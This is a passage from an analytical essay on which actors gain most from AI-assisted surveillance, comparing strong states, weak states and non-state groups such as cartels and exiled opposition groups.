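
### Who gains most

Strong states probably gain most in absolute terms. They already have hackers, informants and stolen data, and AI lets them use material they once lacked the staff to examine. They also have the means to act on what they learn. Israel needed aircraft and bombs as well as Tehran's cameras to kill Khamenei. Open-weight models may narrow the gap between strong and weak states in the ability to analyze data, but they do not provide the means to collect intelligence or act on it.

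Weak states gain power over their own citizens, especially when they buy a finished system or spyware they could not have built. They may also become less secure against stronger states, because they have fewer people to protect the system and depend more on its supplier. A ruler who fears protesters more than foreign air strikes may still consider the system worth having.

Non-state groups may gain the most relative to what they could do before, because they start with much less surveillance capability. They cannot demand phone records or install cameras across a city, but they can buy or steal data from those who do. The Sinaloa cartel, for example, used Mexico City's surveillance network. Such groups also need only a few successes, since a cartel that identifies one informant may frighten many others into silence. Stolen surveillance data can also help a government's critics. In 2021,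 an Iranian exile group leaked hacked footage of guards abusing prisoners in Tehran's Evin prison.
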